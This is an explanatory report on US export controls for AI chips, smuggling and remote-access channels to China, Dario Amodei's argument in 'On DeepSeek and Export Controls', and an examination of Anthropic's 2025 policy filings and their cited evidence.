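# What Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs have said about chip smuggling and export enforcement

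## US chip export rules and how they are evaded

Export controls are laws that forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to apply for a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI models, mainly to keep those chips out of China. The US company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Chinese companies have still obtained large numbers of them, some lawfully and some not. The American companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have told the US government how they think it should respond. Their proposals depend on particular rules, thresholds and chip models, most of which have since changed.

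The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on chips. It decides which products need a licence, for which destinations and buyers, and whether staff should review an application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. BIS explains its reasons most fully in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In 2022 it was worried that foreign military and intelligence services would use AI for planning, autonomous weapons, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. By 2025 it was also worried about models that could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or run cyberattacks. BIS controls chips because a developer needs thousands of them, for months, to train a leading model, and because it regards the compute (computing power) used in training as a reasonable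 proxy for what the model can do.

### From the H100 to the H20

BIS controls chip exports using technical limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new models to fit just below them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800.

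The October 2022 rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. It applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. The new limit was 4,800 TPP, or less for chips that pack their performance into a small area. BIS also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, some of which had been buying through foreign subsidiaries.

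Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of just under 2,400, about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory was fast enough to make it good at running trained AI models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

### The diffusion rule

If export controls cover only China, a buyer in a third country can pass the chips on. The Biden administration responded with the diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by differing amounts for three groups of countries. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls these groups "tiers".

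Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Licence applications for these destinations still faced a presumption of denial. Tier 2 was all other countries, including Poland, India, Singapore and Malaysia.

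Each Tier 2 country got a cap on the chips it could receive under licence between 2025 and 2027. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse applications above it. A government that gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips could get its cap raised by up to 100%. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", accepting security requirements in return for its own, much larger allowance in each country.

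Small purchases needed no licence at all. The limit for these was 26,900,000 TPP, and dividing that by the H100's 15,832 gives 1,699 chips, hence the usual figure of about 1,700. The same division puts the rule's other quantities into chips:

| Quantity in the diffusion rule | TPP | Approximate H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipment that an exporter had to report in advance | 3,200,000 | 200 |
| No-licence threshold | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
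| Tier 2 country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limit of 1,700 chips applied to everything that all exporters together shipped "to a single ultimate consignee per calendar year", though people often mistake it for an order size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined that consignee as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, also describes the limit as per end user, per calendar year. Sales through distributors did not qualify. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days.

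So a smuggler would have gained nothing by splitting a purchase into ten orders, but ten shell companies with no visible common owner could each have claimed 1,700 chips a year. The check on this was largely the buyers' own signed statements.

### What changed after May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with the tiers. Compliance was due by 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations, which left some doubt about which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

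Policy on China itself loosened. In the summer of 2025 the administration agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15% of the revenue, though Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power, more than six times the H20's, and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that into effect on 15 January. Applications to sell China the H200 or anything weaker moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that:

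- US customers would face no delay as a result;
- shipments of the model to China and Macau stayed at or below half of the volume sold for use in the United States;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips before export;
- the buyer screened its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

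In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reluctance in Washington does not seem to have been the only reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China also had its own import licences. In August James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

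On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-family products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A day earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made public *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at a different channel, remote access to chips. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence if they know that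 the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and operators that already had them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, because it sees them as less of a threat. This could become a large loophole, since the same chips can train a language model and an inspector would have to tell the two kinds of work apart.

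The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely transit points for smuggling, unless the buyer belongs to a US company. And it formally repeals the diffusion rule. In early December 2026 the position is this:

- For chips stronger than the H200, the presumption of denial for China still holds.
- For the H200, the H20 and similar chips, BIS still reviews applications case by case. Its summary of the November rule lists no change there, but Nvidia is not shipping.
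- Large-scale rental to Chinese companies from data centres abroad needs a licence, with the exception for recommender systems.
- Exports to the five added countries need a licence, as do exports to a longer list of countries that BIS already controlled before 2025.
- No country has a cap, and the 1,700-chip exemption is gone.

### Four routes to Chinese users

Only one of the routes by which Chinese companies get American chips has been illegal throughout.

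The simplest way for a Chinese company to get US chips is to buy the ones the rules allow. Nvidia sold the H800 to China openly until October 2023, the H20 until April 2025, and the H200 under licence in 2026. A Chinese company that owns thousands of H800s may therefore have broken no law, which is relevant to Dario Amodei's argument about the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Buyers can stockpile chips between the first sign of a restriction and the day it takes effect. How long they have depends on BIS. The diffusion rule gave exporters four months' notice. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way, which leaves little time for a rush of orders.

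Smuggling, which officials also call diversion, means moving controlled chips to a forbidden country or user. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that a Bangkok company in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. These would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, a large share of the few hundred that all of Thailand has. In Singapore the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, faces charges of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

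Remote access lets Chinese users run work on chips that stay outside China. A company in Malaysia, for example, buys the chips lawfully and rents them out over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

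### Megaspeed

Remote access and smuggling can look much the same to outsiders. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. According to press reports collected by Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

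Even that part of the business may have been unlawful, depending on who really owned the chips. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Megaspeed's owners and executives have close ties to China. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees there.

The smuggling allegation rests on an audit of Megaspeed that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips, which left some 50,000 missing. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of diversion, said the company had counted every one. Nvidia has not published the number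 it found on those later visits.

US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, and the Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. A chip missing from an audit justifies an investigation, but it could be in China or in a warehouse nobody had checked yet, and the public evidence does not show which. The rentals are much better documented, and at that scale they would now need a licence.

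### How many chips

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably" make up almost half of China's AI compute. This figure combines smuggling, which is illegal, with remote access, which was mostly legal at the time. No government publishes how many chips are smuggled into China, how many China rents abroad, or how much other compute it has, including chips it makes itself. "Almost half" therefore seems best read as an informed judgement with a wide margin of error in both directions.

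Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences. Nvidia's $2.4 billion figure, which came out six days later, would cover about 70,000 chips at roughly $34,000 each, the price implied by Megaspeed's imports. The difference may be chips that Chinese companies bought but kept outside the mainland. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive claim that she helped to arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how far those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

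The highest estimate is from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power draw. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in customs records. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence, because the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost.

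Estimating the number of chips from gigawatts requires assuming a power draw per chip. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts by itself and about 1.4 with its share of the server, networking and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.1 million chips. If all the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which use about 2 kilowatts each, it would power 750,000.

Public trade data support only part of that estimate. At Megaspeed's average price, 1.1 million chips would cost about $36 billion, while Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics, all in 2026. The rest would have to include trade from earlier years, chips re-exported from the United States (which they believe is the largest source) and trade recorded in the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips looks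 well supported. A total of a million is plausible, but it depends much more on trusting SemiAnalysis.

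## Dario Amodei's argument in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls mattered more than before. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell 17%, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed or that developers no longer needed so many chips. The debate at the time was mostly about DeepSeek and the 50,000 or so Nvidia chips it reportedly had, since the estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips date from 2026.

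### Why DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips keep cutting the cost of reaching any given level, by his guess about fourfold a year. Smarter models are so valuable to developers that they put the savings into training them, and spend as much as before or more.

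Training methods had also changed. Until 2023 developers mostly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began adding a stage of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step, with the largest gains in maths and coding. Spending on this stage was so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei thought this explained R1, because for a short time any company with a strong pretrained model could build a good reasoning model cheaply.

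Amodei compared DeepSeek's V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, by a factor of about two on the cost curve, so a developer keeping pace with the trend would have spent about an eighth of what Sonnet cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $6 million was a fifth of that, slightly behind the trend.

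Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factors of four and two are his guesses. The fourfold figure at least has independent support. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. Together, those rates amount to about a fourfold improvement a year. Amodei did consider it new that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost.

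### Millions of chips

Amodei forecast that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several US companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the result would be a "bipolar" world, which he did not expect to stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI and has a large industrial base to build the weapons. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. A temporary US lead might then become durable, because AI systems can help build better ones.

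He then claimed that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. That holds only if China cannot make enough of its own, and so far he has been right that it can't. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

"Millions of chips" is a loose threshold, though. Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but most were the reduced versions. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at the equivalent of 2.7 or 2.8 million H100s, and the first includes smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented Western ones. Those totals meet the threshold on one reading, but they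 cover a whole industry, whereas Amodei expected multiple US companies to have millions of chips each. A more useful measure is probably how many good chips one Chinese developer could bring together.

### What DeepSeek's chips show

The 50,000 figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which cited anonymous industry sources. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the breakdown. The last column below shows how many H100s would match each group's processing power, using Lin and Heim's figure that the H20 is 6.7 times weaker than the H100.

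| Chip | Reported number | Status in January 2025 | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal to sell to China | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal | 4,500 |

Amodei concluded from DeepSeek's mix of chips that the export controls were "actually working and adapting", since otherwise DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. Most of its chips were either H20s, which he thought the government should ban, or H800s that had probably shipped before they were banned. Only the H100s seemed "very likely to have been smuggled", though he noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules.

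The same table supports a less cheerful reading. Smuggled chips were a fifth of the fleet by number but about two-fifths by processing power. The H800s supplied another two-fifths, and the October 2022 rule was supposed to keep chips of that class out of China. So about four-fifths of DeepSeek's processing power came from chips that US officials had either banned or meant to. (Processing power undersells the H20, whose strength is its memory.)

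Amodei's inference depends on what DeepSeek would have bought without the controls, which he asserts but does not show. DeepSeek's mix of chips indicates that the controls had some effect, but it is consistent with almost any amount of smuggling, small or large. The modest number of smuggled chips is also weak evidence about enforcement before late 2023, because few buyers needed smuggled chips then. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that the H800 was so close to the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legal.

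Prices offer some support for Amodei's argument. Before the April 2025 ban, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s, with the processing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100's worth of processing power. In the smuggling cases Epoch AI lists, an H100 cost about $25,000 from the manufacturer, and smugglers' mark-ups of 50% to 100% would bring it to between $37,500 and $50,000. Some buyers wanted the H20 for its fast memory, and others would not have risked breaking the law at any price. Still, it is hard to see why customers would have spent $18 billion on H20s if smugglers could have supplied all the H100s they wanted.

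### Whether large-scale smuggling is hard to hide

Amodei wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B", and that a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He repeated the point on 5 February 2025 in an interview with the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk. He said people should expect some smuggling, but a Chinese company could not get a million chips that way because they would cost tens of billions of dollars.

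DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, including 10,000 H100s. Later estimates of smuggling are much closer to Amodei's limit of a million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.1 million. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s. That is roughly a third of China's total and about what the US company xAI had at the time. At $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, 466,000 chips would have cost about $15 billion.

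The median is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It chose about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Part of the model follows an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Even so, publicly alleged cases alone add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s.

Those cases suggest that Amodei was half right. A trade this large was hard to hide, and journalists and prosecutors found a good deal of it. But they mostly found it after the chips had gone. Epoch AI makes the distinction that matters here, which is that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods: catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments but does not bring them back. Nor has exposure produced a reliable count. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia testified to the Senate on 3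 December 2026, senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he would not or could not tell them, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The $10 billion line should therefore not be treated as a natural barrier, and the $100 billion line is untested. Amodei always said that the controls had to be well enforced, and leaks on this scale make enforcement both more urgent and less certain to succeed.

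### The security case from RAND and CSIS

Analysts at RAND and CSIS, two Washington-linked research organisations, reached the same conclusion as Amodei through a different argument. They treat DeepSeek's chips as evidence of mistakes in export controls. Lin and Heim point to the H800, smuggling, and delays that gave buyers time to stockpile. According to CSIS, officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China, but Nvidia could slow the links on its existing A100 by blowing fuses built into the chip, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials said the government understood its error by December 2022, but fixing it took ten more months.

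CSIS was also more worried about smuggling. By mid-2024 reporters had spoken to members of eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. CSIS concluded that the controls can at best slow China down, and that even this requires stopping large-scale smuggling.

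Both papers also explain why chips matter beyond the final training run. Developers use most of their computing power on experiments, many of which fail, and on serving users. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a while after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a chip shortage is a much more likely cause.

The best support for this view comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. His remark about the bans seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's chip shortage was not much worse than that of US companies. Both could be true if Liang was thinking of the next model rather than the last one. He was also speaking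 before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which showed how much his team could do with the chips it had.

Anthropic later cited figures consistent with Amodei's argument. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in training was growing about fivefold a year at US labs and threefold at Chinese ones. If both rates held, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power would grow by two-thirds each year and nearly triple in two years. The figures do not separate the effect of export controls from that of US labs' much larger budgets.

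### Objections

A common objection is that scarcity made DeepSeek better. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that Chinese engineers, unable to get enough of the best chips, found efficient methods that American engineers had less need to look for. On this view, when China makes leading chips itself, it will have both the hardware and the methods.

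This argument has some merit. CSIS accepts that some of DeepSeek's techniques specifically suited the H800's slow links between chips. But US labs were pursuing efficiency too, and DeepSeek published its methods, so companies with more chips can apply them at a larger scale. Lin and Heim add that if less computing power led to better innovation, the poorest start-ups would be leading the field. CSIS also notes that Nvidia could not meet demand, so chips sold to China would have left fewer for other customers, mostly American ones.

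The objection became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a post for Anthropic that month, Amodei attributed much of China's progress to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that distillation lets Chinese developers "partially evade chip bans" and get within a few months of the US frontier, though not past it. His 2025 essay took no position on distillation. Taking it into account weakens the link between how many chips a country has and how good its models are.

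Theft would weaken that link further. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter said China could steal the first extremely capable models almost at once. Someone replied that it would still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is much harder. He thought that keeping the best models from state hackers for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with the US government's help. At the time, Anthropic's security was not designed to stop a state. The need for chips to run stolen models still matters, although a country with the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s could run a great many copies.

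The objection that seems to trouble Amodei most is that a race for a lasting lead is itself dangerous. If being ahead might settle the balance of power for good, both sides have a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. He told ChinaTalk that nothing would stop evenly matched rivals from doing this, whereas a two-year US lead would let American labs spend perhaps six months making their systems safe. Export controls widen the lead without requiring the US to go faster. He also said that no gap could exceed two years and that the world would eventually need some form of international governance. This position is much more modest than the "commanding and long-lasting lead" in the essay.

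This only works if US companies slow down when they are ahead. Amodei answered that one law can bind all US companies, while nothing comparable binds the US and China. In September 2026 he was still calling for slower development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). But if Chinese labs are only a few months behind, as he wrote in July, the US lead is too short for a six-month slowdown.

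Other critics reject the goal. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, argues that "national security" is a cover for protecting American economic dominance. Amodei has said he wants China to share AI's benefits, for example by renting US models for drug development while the provider blocks military uses. Americans would still decide what China may use AI for, so this is unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares Wilkins's concern.

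### From Davos to "rampant smuggling"

By January 2026 the more immediate issue was the decision to allow H200 sales to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He argued that the US is "many years ahead of China" in making chips, so it would be giving away its main advantage. He was criticising Nvidia, a major investor in Anthropic according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that would have used the chips.

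The comparison with nuclear weapons is overblown for a chip that also runs chatbots, but Amodei's concern about quantity was reasonable. The think tank Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, the same number that Amodei had thought would be hard to smuggle. Nvidia sold far fewer before it stopped shipping them.

Amodei's language on smuggling has also changed. In January 2025 he cited DeepSeek's chips as evidence that the loopholes were closing. In the July 2026 post for Anthropic, he called on the government to "crack down on the rampant smuggling" of chips and on the workarounds that give China access to them.

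## Anthropic's 2025 filings on smuggling and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic made specific requests to the US government, based on Amodei's argument, in two letters in the spring of 2025. On 6 March Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. A little over one of the letter's ten pages was about export controls. On 29 April the company wrote to the Commerce Department about the diffusion rule alone, sixteen days before exporters had to comply with it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) repeats much of the wording of the March letter.

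| Subject | 6 March 2025 | 29 April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Restrict sales to China | Praise for the new restriction |
| Agreements with governments | A condition for high-risk countries to host more than 50,000 US chips | Same condition, now covering remote access; more chips for Tier 2 countries that sign |
| No-licence threshold | Lower it from 1,700 H100s | Same request |
| BIS | More money for enforcement | More money, plus analytic and monitoring resources |
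| Timing of the diffusion rule | No request | Keep the rule and its deadlines while making any changes |

### What Anthropic asked for

Selling the H20 to China was still legal in March. Anthropic conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training, but said it excelled at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. BIS's limits were based on processing power, so they did not cover the fast memory that makes a chip good at generating text. The government restricted the H20 in April, before Anthropic's second letter.

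Smuggling through third countries is harder to stop because BIS can punish American exporters but has no police powers in countries such as Malaysia. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, take measures against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The diffusion rule already let governments earn a higher cap by giving assurances, but Anthropic would have made an agreement compulsory for the riskiest countries. In April it also suggested letting countries with good data-centre security move up a tier.

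Anthropic did not name the high-risk countries or make clear whether the 50,000-chip limit applied to each data centre or to a whole country. Nvidia's auditors went to eight data-centre operators to look for Megaspeed's chips, so a limit for each data centre might never have applied to Megaspeed.

In March, Anthropic proposed that the agreements deal with chips smuggled to China. In April, it broadened this to smuggling "or remote access compute to China". Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal under US rules at the time, so Anthropic was asking other governments to restrict something its own government allowed. It would have been more natural to ask BIS to change the US rule first.

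Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS, arguing that controls work only if someone enforces them, but did not suggest an amount. This was probably its least controversial request and the one the others depended on, since a licence requirement does little if nobody checks where the chips end up.

### The 1,700-chip threshold

Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each. If ten buyers in Tier 2 countries had each ordered 1,600, together they would have got 16,000 chips worth about $376 million, more chips than the 10,000 H100s that DeepSeek reportedly had. No official would have had to approve the orders, because purchases below the threshold did not need a licence or count towards a country's cap.

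Both letters treated the threshold as a limit on orders. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), posted the next day, warned that "people can make multiple purchases just under this limit". That was wrong for a single buyer, since the limit was an annual total. The loophole was real, but Anthropic described it badly, because the example works only if the ten buyers are shell companies with no visible common owner.

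It is also unclear how much a lower threshold would have helped. With a threshold of 500 chips, a smuggler would need 32 shell companies to get the same 16,000 chips. That means more paperwork and more chances of being caught, but someone who can set up ten shell companies can probably set up 32. A lower threshold would also make more legitimate buyers wait for licences. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and left the number to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from four government departments. Checking who really owned each buyer would probably have prevented more smuggling than changing the threshold.

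### Checking the footnotes

The March letter contained no examples of smuggling. In April, Anthropic gave several footnoted examples, but most of them do not support its point.

Anthropic wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps" and packing graphics chips alongside live lobsters. In *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, Combs followed up Anthropic's footnotes for both examples. The baby bump, from 2022, held 202 Intel processors and nine phones. The title of the article Anthropic cited identifies the processors as Alder Lake chips, which are made for ordinary personal computers.

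Hong Kong Customs (2023) found the lobsters in the boot of a car it stopped at a border bridge in April 2023, together with 70 of what it called "high-value computer display cards". According to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*, the customs photograph appears to show Nvidia's Quadro K2200, an entry-level card from 2014 with 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100. Customs valued the whole haul, including the lobsters, at about $76,500, so the cards were worth at most $1,100 each. Tom's Hardware also suggests a motive unrelated to export controls: Hong Kong has no sales tax, while the mainland charges up to 13%.

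The "major smuggling operation" that Anthropic cited sent 53,000 "banned American chips" worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 per chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. Anthropic's source, the Tom's Hardware article *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, describes them as chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones.

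The Korean case is still somewhat relevant, because it was a real breach of export controls and worked much as AI chip smuggling does. Official distributors sold only to buyers who confirmed that they were the final users and promised not to re-export. The smugglers got a telecoms equipment maker to order more than it needed, then flew the surplus to China in small packages disguised as samples, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*. Anthropic could have used the case to show how easily a buyer's signed promise fails, but it cited the number of chips instead, which has little bearing on AI.

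The claim about stockpiling has a similar weakness. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were stockpiling aggressively before the diffusion rule's May deadline, and that any pause would encourage more. But its figures were for imports of chip-making machines in 2023 and $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20. They show that Chinese buyers hurry to beat restrictions, which makes stockpiling through third countries likely but doesn't establish that it was happening.

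Anthropic's best evidence was a footnote citing a report in The Information on smuggling operations that handled deals worth more than $100 million. The report is consistent with CSIS's description of eight smuggling networks. Anthropic would have made a stronger case by citing only this source, without the more colourful ones.

### The Singapore case

Anthropic's most consequential error was about Singapore. It wrote that prosecutors there had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But its source, Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025), said that Singapore firms were accused of fraudulently supplying US servers to Malaysia. That June, Yong reported for Reuters that the link to DeepSeek came from local media. Singapore's home affairs minister had said it was not clear whether Malaysia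 was the servers' final destination.

The sum also combines two sets of transactions. According to Singapore Law Watch, prosecutors said the case against Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, of the server company Aperia, involved about $250 million, and the case against Li Ming, who controlled a different company, involved about $140 million.

Prosecutors have since charged a fourth person, in April 2026, and in July they brought more charges against the individuals and charged four companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and a colleague told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Police say Wei put some of the proceeds into a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. They do not mention DeepSeek.

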